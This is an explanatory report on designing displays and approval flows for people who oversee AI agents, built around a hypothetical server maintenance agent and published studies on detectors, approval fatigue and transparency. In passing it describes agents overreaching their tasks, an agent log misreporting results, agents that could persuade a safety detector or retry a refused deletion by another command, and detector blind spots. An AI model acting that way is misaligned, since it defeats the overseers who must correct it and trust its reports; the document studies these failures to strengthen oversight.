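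This result is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to the display alone. Waypoint also instructs the agent to check each condition and record the evidence, and the two sets of requirements differed in both type and number. The evidence also comes from the agent, not an independent source.

The experiment gives a strong reason to compare the work with the plan even when the tests pass. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, but one had stopped after the server-side work and left out the web and mobile changes in its plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed some developers who treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and those developers would have missed the omission.

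Developers planned better with Waypoint but took longer, averaging 18.0 minutes to review and revise a plan, compared with 8.2 minutes without it. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes (3.88 against 3.38 out of 5), although they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. The quiz had only three questions, so it could have missed a real difference, but a well-organised plan may also make people overestimate how much they understand.

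Waypoint's record of departures is mainly for reading afterwards. LivePlan, a system by the team behind the bug-fixing study, checks each step the agent proposes before it runs. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* that it detects problems with fixed rules, so no language model has to judge whether the agent is on track. It blocks serious departures, such as submitting a fix without validating it. If the agent is only being inefficient, for instance by searching for a long time, LivePlan lets it continue but sends it advice.

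LivePlan raised the share of bugs fixed by an average of 9.9 percentage points across the models and sets of bugs tested. That figure overstates what marking departures from a plan can achieve, because LivePlan's rules also detect repetition and a stronger model writes some of the advice. LivePlan also corrects the agent directly, so the result doesn't show that human operators would benefit from the same warnings.

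LivePlan's division between serious and minor problems would still suit a display for the maintenance agent, with one change. After blocking several actions in a row, LivePlan lets the next one through so that the agent doesn't get stuck. This is reasonable for a code fix that someone can reject later, but if the maintenance agent keeps trying to delete backups that it hasn't copied, the software should hold the deletion until the engineer decides.

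Sometimes the agent will have a good reason to change the plan. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again when a plan's scope, assumptions or supporting evidence change. If the other storage turns out to be full and the agent now plans to delete the backups without copying them, the engineer's earlier approval no longer covers the deletion. If the agent updates server 7 before server 6, a note on the display is enough.

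## What to show first, and when to interrupt

If the maintenance agent updates server 7 before server 6, the engineer can find out the next time they look at the screen. If it is about to delete backups that it hasn't copied, the next look may come too late. A display can put a piece of information in one of three places:

- **Always visible:** on the screen whenever the engineer looks, such as the name of the server the agent is working on.
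- **On request:** a click away, such as the full action log.
- **Interruption:** a sound or phone alert that reaches the engineer during other work.

Each item that is always visible draws attention away from the items near it. Information available on request helps only people who think to ask for it. An interruption breaks the engineer's train of thought, and every needless one makes the next easier to ignore.

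### A rule for sorting

The choice can be made by comparing three lengths of time:

- **H**, the time left until harm becomes permanent
- **L**, the time until the operator will next look at the display
- **A**, the time the operator needs to understand the problem and act on it.

If H is shorter than A, no message can help, so software has to hold the action until the operator decides. If H is longer than A but shorter than L + A, the display should interrupt. If H is longer than L + A, the operator will see the item in time without an interruption.

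Suppose the engineer is in a meeting and won't look at the screen for an hour:

| Event | Time until permanent harm (H) | Time needed to act (A) | What the display should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A command would delete the only backups | Under a second | 5 minutes | Hold the command and ask |
| Server 8 is offline, and the company allows 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | Interrupt |
| The disk will be full in nine hours | 9 hours | 10 minutes | Keep it visible |
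| The agent downloaded the update from a slower source | None | None | Offer it on request |

H combines urgency with reversibility. A deletion that can be undone for 48 hours gives the operator 48 hours to react, however fast the command runs. A covers whether the operator can act at all. If the operator has no authority over the payment system, an alert about it should go to someone who does.

Many items, like the last one in the table, have no deadline. Those that change what the rest of the screen means, such as "live" or "test", should stay visible. The others should be available on request.

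Holding an action also reduces the need to interrupt. Once software has stopped the deletion, the backups are safe and the request can wait silently in a list. It needs to make a sound only if waiting does damage, for example when a half-updated server is offline.

The estimate of H, like a risk rating, shouldn't come from the agent. Software can check the backup system instead, and should treat an action as permanent when nobody knows whether it can be undone.

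### Twenty-four Army aviators and an extra panel

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested how a permanently visible panel about automation affects a busy person. At a US Army laboratory, 24 aviators did four tasks at once on a simple simulator. They switched off warning lights that timed out after five seconds, retuned radios when they heard their call sign, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks. Automation could take over a task when a model estimated that the aviator had too much to do, and return it when the load fell.

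One display had only a row of switches for the automation. The other added a panel with the estimated workload, the thresholds at which the automation would step in or withdraw, and some control over how it decided. Aviators used each display with two handoff methods. In a voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff and the aviator decided whether to make it. In a forced handoff, the automation took or returned the task by itself. Every aviator worked for ten minutes with each of the four combinations.

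Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and lowered both comprehension and projection. They recommend leaving such information off the screen during demanding flight and offering it on demand. But the averages they publish support only part of that conclusion:

| Average score | Switches only, forced | Switches only, voluntary | With panel, forced | With panel, voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
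| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Comprehension did fall with the panel, but projection rose and self-rated workload hardly moved. The conclusion that workload rose comes from an analysis that combined ten measures. Multitasking efficiency, the measure that separated the displays most clearly, was also better on average with the panel (0.76 and 0.83, against 0.62 and 0.64). Mislabelled columns can't explain the conflict between the averages and the conclusion, because swapping them would turn the fall in comprehension into a rise. Unless the researchers can reconcile the two, the study is poor evidence that showing an automated system's reasoning raises workload.

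Another weakness of the projection score is that one of its questions was how many seconds remained until the next request to rate workload, which has little to do with predicting what the automation would do.

Comprehension fell more with forced handoffs (by 0.13) than with voluntary ones (by 0.03), possibly because the thresholds are worth reading for someone who must decide whether to accept a handoff but distract someone who has no choice.

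Comprehension was also better on both displays when handoffs were voluntary. Memory may explain part of this, since one question asked which tasks had recently been automated, and people remember changes they made themselves. Still, the result is a reason for the maintenance agent to ask before handing over work. If it can't repair server 8, it should leave the server in a stable state and wait for the engineer to accept the job, instead of handing it over halfway through a repair.

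### Why the same information can help or distract

Extra information had a clearer benefit in an experiment reported in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023). In it, 22 students supervised an assistant that recommended uncrewed vehicles for missions and a system that kept a ship on its path. When the displays included the agents' reasoning, self-rated workload fell from about 42 to 36 out of 100 and accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%.

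Students using the vehicle assistant had the scoring formulas with either display, but only the fuller one showed the calculation worked out, which saved them a step in their decision. Projections helped the IMPACT participants, whose main job was also to make a decision, in their case between two plans. The aviators' panel explained when automation would take over a task. This didn't help them put out lights or tune radios, and reading it took their eyes off lights that lasted five seconds.

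The engineer may write code and review an agent's approval requests on the same afternoon. A permanent panel of the agent's reasons distracts them while they write code. The reasons belong in the approval request, which the engineer opens when they are ready to make the decision.

People don't always ask for detail when it matters most, so offering everything on request doesn't avoid the problem. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let people choose how much detail to see about a system's advice on uncrewed vehicles. Participants chose more detail on 41% of missions. They did so more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would have serious consequences. Being able to choose did not lead to more accurate use of the advice than a fixed display did.

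In that study, a fixed, more detailed display didn't improve accuracy either, though it sped up decisions. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled the study with their earlier experiments on the same task, they found that more detail improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload. An easy decision can still be dangerous, such as whether to approve "delete backups older than 90 days", so the facts that could reveal a permanent loss should appear in the request without a click.

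### Fifty-two alerts for two harmful actions

Interruptions usually depend on a detector, software that judges which actions look harmful. Suppose the maintenance agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 2 are harmful. The detector catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

- real alerts: 0.95 × 2 = 1.9
- false alarms: 0.05 × 998 = 49.9
- share of alerts that are real: 1.9 / (1.9 + 49.9) = 3.7%

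The engineer gets about 52 alerts a day, and fewer than one in 25 is real. Harmful actions are rare in daily work, so false alerts outnumber real ones even though the detector flags only a small share of harmless actions. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, 95% of the detector's alerts would be real.

Making the detector more sensitive would hardly help. If it caught every harmful action, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 3.9%. Halving the false alarms would nearly double the current share, to 7.1%.

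Real detectors trade one kind of error for the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the two stages of a detector that blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first has flagged. If these rates held for the maintenance agent, and each flag became an alert, the result would be:

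| Detector | Alerts per day | Share that are real | One harmful action slips through every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 52 | 3.7% | 10 days |
| First stage alone (misses 6.6%, wrongly flags 8.5%) | 87 | 2.2% | 8 days |
| Both stages (misses 17%, wrongly flags 0.4%) | 6 | 29% | 3 days |

The two-stage detector misses the most real cases (17%), though that figure is based on only 52 of them. It can still be the safest of the three, because an alert prevents harm only if the engineer reads it properly. It is safer than the detector in the example if that detector's long list of alerts reduces the engineer's chance of recognising a real one by more than about an eighth (1 − 0.83 / 0.95). *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues more generally that reviewers tire, so the safest approach is to interrupt them about some things but not everything.

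The sorting rule can cut false alarms without a better detector. Suppose only 40 of the 1,000 actions could do permanent harm, including the 2 harmful ones. If only flagged actions from this group interrupt the engineer, the engineer gets 1.9 real alerts and 0.05 × 38 = 1.9 false ones a day, so half are real. The other 48 flags can wait as marks in a list. This works only if the software correctly identifies which actions could do permanent harm, because a harmful action misclassified as reversible would go to the list instead of interrupting the engineer.

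### Approval fatigue

People who answer one permission request after another tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of requests Claude Code users approve had reached 97% by August 2026, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented.

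A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. In the example above, a perfect reviewer who saw every action would approve 99.8% of them. People may also reject plans because they want a different feature, not because they have spotted a danger.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

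The decline fits fatigue, but the bigger problem is that five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Rest breaks alone would not prevent most of these approvals. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so engineers responsible for a live database might well do better.

Some requests also give even a careful reader too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 where users had switched off the prompts and 31 where the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

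*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the missing information is sometimes in earlier steps. Suppose the maintenance agent copies customer records into a temporary folder, then asks to make that folder public so that a colleague can download a log. The request looks harmless to an engineer who doesn't know about the copying, so the display should show the consequence, "anyone on the internet could read 40,000 customer records", next to the command.

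### Letting software answer first

Anthropic's response was auto mode, which replaces most requests with automatic checks. In August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. It sorts actions largely by the harm they could do. It allows file reads, which change nothing, and edits inside the project, which the user can review through version control. The two-stage detector judges most other actions, including commands and web requests.

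The detector receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the detector to approve a command. When the detector blocks a command, the agent tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

In the testers' experiment, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped 6 that auto mode let through, so adding their review after auto mode's would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

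Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison is with inattentive review. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include much of the maintenance agent's work.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the detector correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Engineers in a hurry could make the same mistake, so an approval request should quote the instruction that supposedly covers the action. An engineer who sees "free up some disk space" beside "delete all database backups" can easily tell that the instruction doesn't authorise the deletion.

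### Fewer requests, batches and a first opinion

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies for fatigue from research on automation and human-computer interaction. They argue for these remedies but do not test them on agents.

The company can reduce requests to the engineer by deciding in advance what the agent may do without asking. The engineer can then focus on decisions that need human judgement. For example, the maintenance agent might be allowed to restart test servers freely but need approval to delete a backup.

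People who write their own permission rules may allow an agent to do too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than those who approved actions one at a time. Even the people approving actions one at a time allowed 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. Company-wide rules may do better than rules each engineer writes alone, if their author has time to think and they are checked against past incidents.

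Software shouldn't infer rules from repeated approvals either. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of preference. If the engineer has approved fifty restarts, the display can suggest a rule, but the engineer should have to read and accept it.

In **batch review**, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together. An engineer can spot the odd one out among twelve configuration changes more easily when they appear side by side than when they arrive as twelve separate requests. Batches suit work that someone can undo, but before an action such as a deletion, the agent has to stop, ask about it separately, and wait for an answer.

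The batches shouldn't grow too large. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming work at points during a task to confirming it all at the end. The experiment measured preference rather than errors caught, but finding a mistake early also leaves less work to redo. For the update of twelve servers, a sensible first batch is one server, followed by the other eleven if the first update goes well.

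The display can have the operator record a judgement before it shows the agent's recommendation. This counters anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. For example, an engineer deciding whether to delete some backup files would see the list of files and the state of the other backups, choose "delete", "keep" or "unsure", and only then read why the agent recommends deleting them. If the engineer's choice differs from the agent's recommendation, the engineer has a reason to look again.

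This takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. If every restart required a written opinion, the engineer would soon click "unsure" each time. It's better to save this step for actions that nobody can undo.

The same paper proposes enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and splitting long jobs among several people. It also recommends that the overseer not benefit personally from approving the work. An engineer whose bonus depends on finishing updates quickly has a reason to approve deletions, however good the display is.

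### One operator, many agents

Everything so far assumes one agent. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most often three. The developers started extra agents to fill the time spent waiting for the first. They then failed to notice when agents had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which window belonged to which task.

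Operators can't read everything one agent writes, let alone three, however closely they watch. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced text about six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads.

Supervising agents at the same time is harder than supervising them one at a time, even if the total work stays the same. In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, 12 students handled the same number of tasks with one agent at a time or with two at once. With two, their workload rose from about 40 to 48 out of 100, and their rating of their own situation awareness fell from about 25 to 17. Awareness was lowest when the two agents did different jobs. The sample is small and self-rated awareness is a poor measure of actual awareness, but the result suggests giving one engineer several maintenance agents before adding an agent that writes contracts.

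A simple calculation shows where the limit lies. Suppose each agent needs four decisions an hour and each decision takes two minutes:

| Agents | Minutes of decisions per hour |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 24 |
| 6 | 48 |
| 8 | 64 |

With eight agents, the engineer can keep up only by spending less than two minutes on each decision. With six, they can keep up on average, but some have to wait when several requests arrive together. False alarms also grow in proportion to the number of agents, so six agents that each cause 52 alerts a day would cause 312.

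Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a dashboard that shows the state of all agents in one place, marks those waiting for input and summarises what each has done. It also included tools for planning tasks and logging the agents' work. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised an average of one more agent at peak, and reported that keeping track took less effort.

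They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. A person can know that agent 4 has finished without knowing whether its work is right. The researchers recommend pairing the overview with quick access to the evidence, so that one click on an agent opens the change it made and the test results.

Under the sorting rule, the agent with the shortest H would come first in the overview. An agent that has left a live server offline would come before one that has paused safely, even if the paused agent has waited longer. Sorting by latest activity would instead put the busiest agent at the top, although it may need nothing.

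### The maintenance agent's display

The engineer who monitors one maintenance agent alongside other work needs a small area that is always visible, a list of requests, and a more detailed layer that stays closed most of the day.

| Panel | What it shows | Where it goes | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surroundings | The server's name; "live" or "test" from the company's list; a warning if the agent's own entry differs | Always visible | Changes the meaning of every other item |
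| Plan | The approved steps, any departures, the next step that nobody can undo and when it is due | Always visible | Lets the engineer decide when to look again |
| Pause | A button, and the state the servers would be in after a pause | Always visible | The engineer may have no time to search for it |
| Requests | Held actions, with the most urgent first | A list, with a sound only if waiting does harm | The agent has stopped, so most requests can wait |
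| Alarms | An outage nearing the company's limit; repeated blocked attempts at the same deletion | Interruption | The engineer can still act, but not if they find out an hour later |
| Changes to review | Reversible changes in batches, with flagged ones and departures first | On request, with a reminder at the end of each batch | Nothing is lost if the engineer reads them later |
| Details | The action log, the full comparison of reasons, the agent's risk setting and a labelled summary of its written reasoning | On request | Useful for investigating or changing limits, distracting otherwise |

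When the surroundings panel shows a mismatch, the software should hold the next command that changes anything and add it to the requests. A coloured warning is enough before a command that only reads files.

The risk setting is in the details because it rarely changes and the engineer can't use it to judge a single deletion. When the agent proposes something that would break a limit, such as a repair that could cause a five-hour outage, the limit appears in the request.

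A request to delete backups needs the most care, and its contents should appear in this order:

1. **The consequence:** "Deletes 14 database backups from a live server. No other tested copy exists. Nobody can undo this."
2. **The authority:** "Your instruction was: install the update on all servers."
3. **The cost of refusing:** "The update waits. The disk will be full in nine hours."
4. **The engineer's own view:** delete, keep or unsure.
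5. **The agent's reasons:** "For: the update starts 40 minutes sooner. Against: nobody can restore these backups."
6. **The answer:** approve, refuse this command, or refuse any deletion of backups.

The first three come from the company's systems and the engineer's own instructions, so a mistaken or persuasive agent can't change them. The engineer sees the agent's reasons after forming a view. The last line offers two kinds of refusal because, as Salerno and colleagues recommend, a system should distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. Otherwise the agent might respond to a refusal by deleting the same files with a different command.

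If the engineer doesn't answer, the files stay where they are. A request that arrives during the meeting makes no sound at first, since the disk has nine hours left. If the meeting runs on and the remaining time gets close to what the engineer needs to free space safely, the display interrupts the engineer with the same request.

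## Whether these displays help people catch errors

The request to delete backups puts the consequence before the agent's reasons. That order seems sensible, but only a test can show whether it would lead engineers to refuse more bad deletions. The argument for this or any other display has four premises. The first three are Gaube and colleagues' conditions for successful monitoring: the fact that reveals the error is present, the operator notices it, and the operator understands it. The fourth is that the fact is usable, meaning the operator can still act on it and does.

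Every premise has to hold, so the chance of catching an error is a product:

P(caught) = P(present) × P(noticed, if present) × P(understood, if noticed) × P(usable, if understood)

If each of these is 90%, the engineer catches 66% of errors. If the engineer notices only half of the facts that reveal errors and the rest stay at 90%, the engineer catches 36%. Adding information until the display contains every such fact raises this only to 41%. If the extra information also lowers the share of these facts the engineer notices from 50% to 40%, the engineer catches 32%, less than before the information was added.

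### Checking a web agent with a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. The display listed the agent's plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots and a live view of the browser. Participants could edit the plan or take over the browser, so a wrong result was a failure of the person and the agent together. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, these were the results:

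| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The log reported three items in the cart, which held two |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | Usually, the agent didn't scroll to the section it needed |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find |

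The participant with the pizza order read the log and believed it. The browser showed the fact that would have revealed the error, but the log contained a false statement instead. In the recipe task, the clue was that the agent had never opened a particular section, which a list of the agent's actions would not show.

The agent estimated the aquarium price in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Two participants also noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. When they asked for residents' prices, the agent did not meet both requests.

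People can also notice a problem and not act on it. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and trusted the result anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. The second decision is reasonable for someone planning a dinner, so the number of "errors" depends partly on who sets the standard, although some omissions, such as a missing database backup, would be errors by any standard.

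People in the study often accepted wrong results even though they had a full trace. The study had no group without a trace, so it doesn't show how much the trace helped.

### A flowchart, citations or a list of requirements

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter accounts of the agent's work:

- **Flowchart:** boxes and arrows for the main steps.
- **Citations:** a written justification of the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots.
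- **Requirements and assumptions:** a checklist of what must be true of a correct answer, and a list of choices the agent made that affected it, such as assuming that the family would bring no guests to the aquarium.

Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished answers. The full trace was still available. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
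| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 10 of 12 | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 12 of 12 | 9.0 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a failure of understanding, because a sensible plan is little evidence that the agent carried out each step well. The flowchart presented the process most prominently and did worst. For the maintenance agent, a flowchart showing "check backups, delete originals, install update" would look right even if the agent had checked the backups of a different server.

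The ranking is uncertain. Participants used each design on different tasks, and only two of each design's tasks had wrong answers, so the flowchart's two errors may have been harder to spot. The 95% ranges from a standard calculation also overlap, at about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and 45% to 81% for the requirements. Participants also spent longest with the requirements and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of the benefit may have come from this extra checking.

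### Faster and more confident, with the same errors missed

The final design attached the requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark for "unknown" or a red cross for "contradicted", and a click led to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

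| Measure | Ordinary trace | New design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All answers judged correctly | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

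Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues publish percentages and averages from which the counts can be calculated. The counts show that people caught exactly as many errors as before, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer needless rejections.

The change in confidence could matter more than the time saved. With the ordinary trace, people who had missed an error felt less sure than people who had rightly accepted an answer, and that doubt could have prompted a second look. With the new design, the two groups were about equally sure, so an engineer who reopens only the approvals that felt uncertain could no longer rely on that feeling to find missed errors.

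The researchers suspect that the green ticks were partly responsible. They had added the ticks by hand, following the agent's own reasoning, so the display showed a tick even when the agent wrongly wrote that it had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check the parts with an obvious right answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

With 12 people, none of these effects is estimated precisely. Each is given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

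| Effect of the new design | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when catching an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for time includes zero, so even the faster error finding could be due to chance. The interval for accuracy ranges from some harm to a large improvement, so the design could still help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in caught errors from 54% to 70%, researchers would need roughly 140 wrong answers per display, and this study had 24.

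Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Because all the answers were already finished, the experiment couldn't test whether anyone would stop an agent in time.

### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews can make up for small samples by combining experiments. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) covered five experiments, including the two from IMPACT. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covered 17. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) found 46 suitable experiments and combined ten of them statistically. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies.

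| Review | What it examined | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bhaskara | How displays with more or less information affect operators | Showing the agent's reasoning generally helped, but further information sometimes made performance worse |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | How transparency affects awareness, workload and performance | An overall trend towards benefit, with variation between tasks and agents |
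| Rajabiyazdi | Whether transparency improves task performance on average | No reliable average gain |
| *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* | What goes along with situation awareness | A moderate positive link with task performance |

In the largest review, people who were more aware of a situation tended to perform better, but the review didn't test displays. The correlation could be partly because experienced people do well on both. Even if awareness does improve performance, a display would improve performance less than it improves awareness, unless it also helped in some other way. For example, if a display raised awareness by half a standard deviation and the correlation between awareness and performance were 0.3, a typical "moderate" value, performance would rise by only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 standard deviations.

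The other reviews differ in how they treat the results. Van de Merwe and colleagues grouped the experiments by task and looked for a pattern across them. Rajabiyazdi calculated the size of each effect and then the average. The two methods can lead to different conclusions because most experiments can point towards a benefit while the average is still too uncertain to rule out zero. Rajabiyazdi concludes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that the ten experiments aren't enough to conclude that transparency improves performance on average, which is a weaker claim than that it has no effect.

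An average also says little about the next display if the true effect varies from one setting to another. Rajabiyazdi therefore recommends a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, comparable setting would probably fall. Suppose ten experiments give an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.1, and the true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.4:

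- 95% confidence interval for the average: 0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.1, or about 0.1 to 0.5
- 95% prediction interval for a new setting: 0.3 ± 2.31 × √(0.4² + 0.1²), or about −0.65 to 1.25

In this invented case, transparency helps on average, but a company that installs a new display could still make its operators worse.

There is good reason to expect such variation. Van de Merwe and colleagues found promising effects on awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. They didn't conclude the same for people who only monitored. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments with licensed crews in nuclear power plant simulators. Transparency appeared to help in the first two, where it applied to automation of individual components, such as controllers and safety interlocks. The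 results differed in the third, where automation carried out whole procedures and had its own agent displays. The maintenance agent is more like the automation in the third experiment.

"Transparency" also covers very different information. In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts using a machine-learning system. The display showed which sensor features had counted most, the system's decision rules, or both. There was no evidence that any of this improved the students' performance, their workload or how they relied on the system. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), by contrast, more transparency led people to use the advice more accurately, decide faster and have a lower workload.

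Sargent and colleagues (2023) cover 81 experiments on transparency, more than the other reviews. Rajabiyazdi describes their statistical results as partial and acknowledges gaps in the ten-experiment analysis too. Some experiments reported too little information to be included, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked the quality of the rest or whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. If they had, the true average would probably be lower than the published one.

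### Measures of awareness and error detection

The reviews also depend on what researchers chose to measure. Of Rajabiyazdi's 46 experiments, 38 measured trust and only 12 measured situation awareness.

A trust rating can't show whether a display helps people catch errors, because it doesn't measure whether the agent deserved the trust. The RoboLeader group that trusted the agent most was not the best at rejecting its bad advice. Trying to adjust people's trust directly may not help either. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* also tested feedback meant to match people's trust to the system's reliability, but the feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate.

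Preferences can be misleading in the same way. Eight participants in the second Magentic-UI study ranked the displays by how well each supported checking. On average, they ranked the full trace highest, even though people who used it in the first study had accepted many wrong results.

In the Tromsø researchers' pause-and-ask technique, the score is the share of questions that people answer correctly. If the questions concern facts that matter to the decision, the score measures whether people noticed and understood those facts, but not whether they would act on them.

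*Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that having to freeze a simulation limits the method in real settings, and investigates brain measurements as an alternative. The company can't freeze a live server, but it could replay an old session on the test copy, stop just before a deletion and ask the engineer whether another usable backup exists. Asking engineers how aware they felt is easier but much less reliable. In the aviator study, the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory used both self-ratings and questions asked during freezes.

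**Error detection.** Counting caught errors comes closer to what a company cares about, but researchers must count needless rejections too. An engineer who refuses every request catches every error. One way to combine the two counts is a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of wrong actions rejected) − z(share of right actions rejected)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose engineers with display A reject 80% of wrong actions and 40% of right ones, while those with display B reject 60% and 10%. Then d′, the difference between the z values of the two shares, is about 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B. Display B helps people tell wrong actions from right ones better, even though they catch fewer errors with it.

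That wouldn't make B the right choice for backup deletions, where a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary refusal. A company could keep display B and instruct engineers to refuse when in doubt. Researchers should therefore report both shares along with any combined score.

### Planting errors on purpose

Real errors are too rare in daily work to measure how reliably someone catches them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output and recording whether the operator catches them. Anthropic did this on a large scale by swapping a dangerous command into each paid tester's session.

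For the maintenance agent, software could occasionally add a fake request to delete a directory that appears to hold the only backups. Clicking "approve" would only record the answer and tell the engineer that the request was a test.

Different planted errors can show which premise fails. Suppose an agent asks to delete a backup, and the error is clear only from the fact that the newest other backup is three months old. If engineers catch the error when the date is in the request but miss it when they have to click to see the date, they aren't finding the fact. If they miss it in both cases, the company can ask them afterwards what the date was. An engineer who remembers the date saw it but didn't realise what it meant for the deletion.

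A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how well one person catches errors. If an engineer catches 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 49% to 94%, and at one planted error a week, collecting that data takes more than two months. Comparing two displays across a whole team is a better use of the data than ranking individuals. Planting errors more often would produce results sooner, but engineers would start to expect them, so the measured detection rate would be higher than the rate for real errors.

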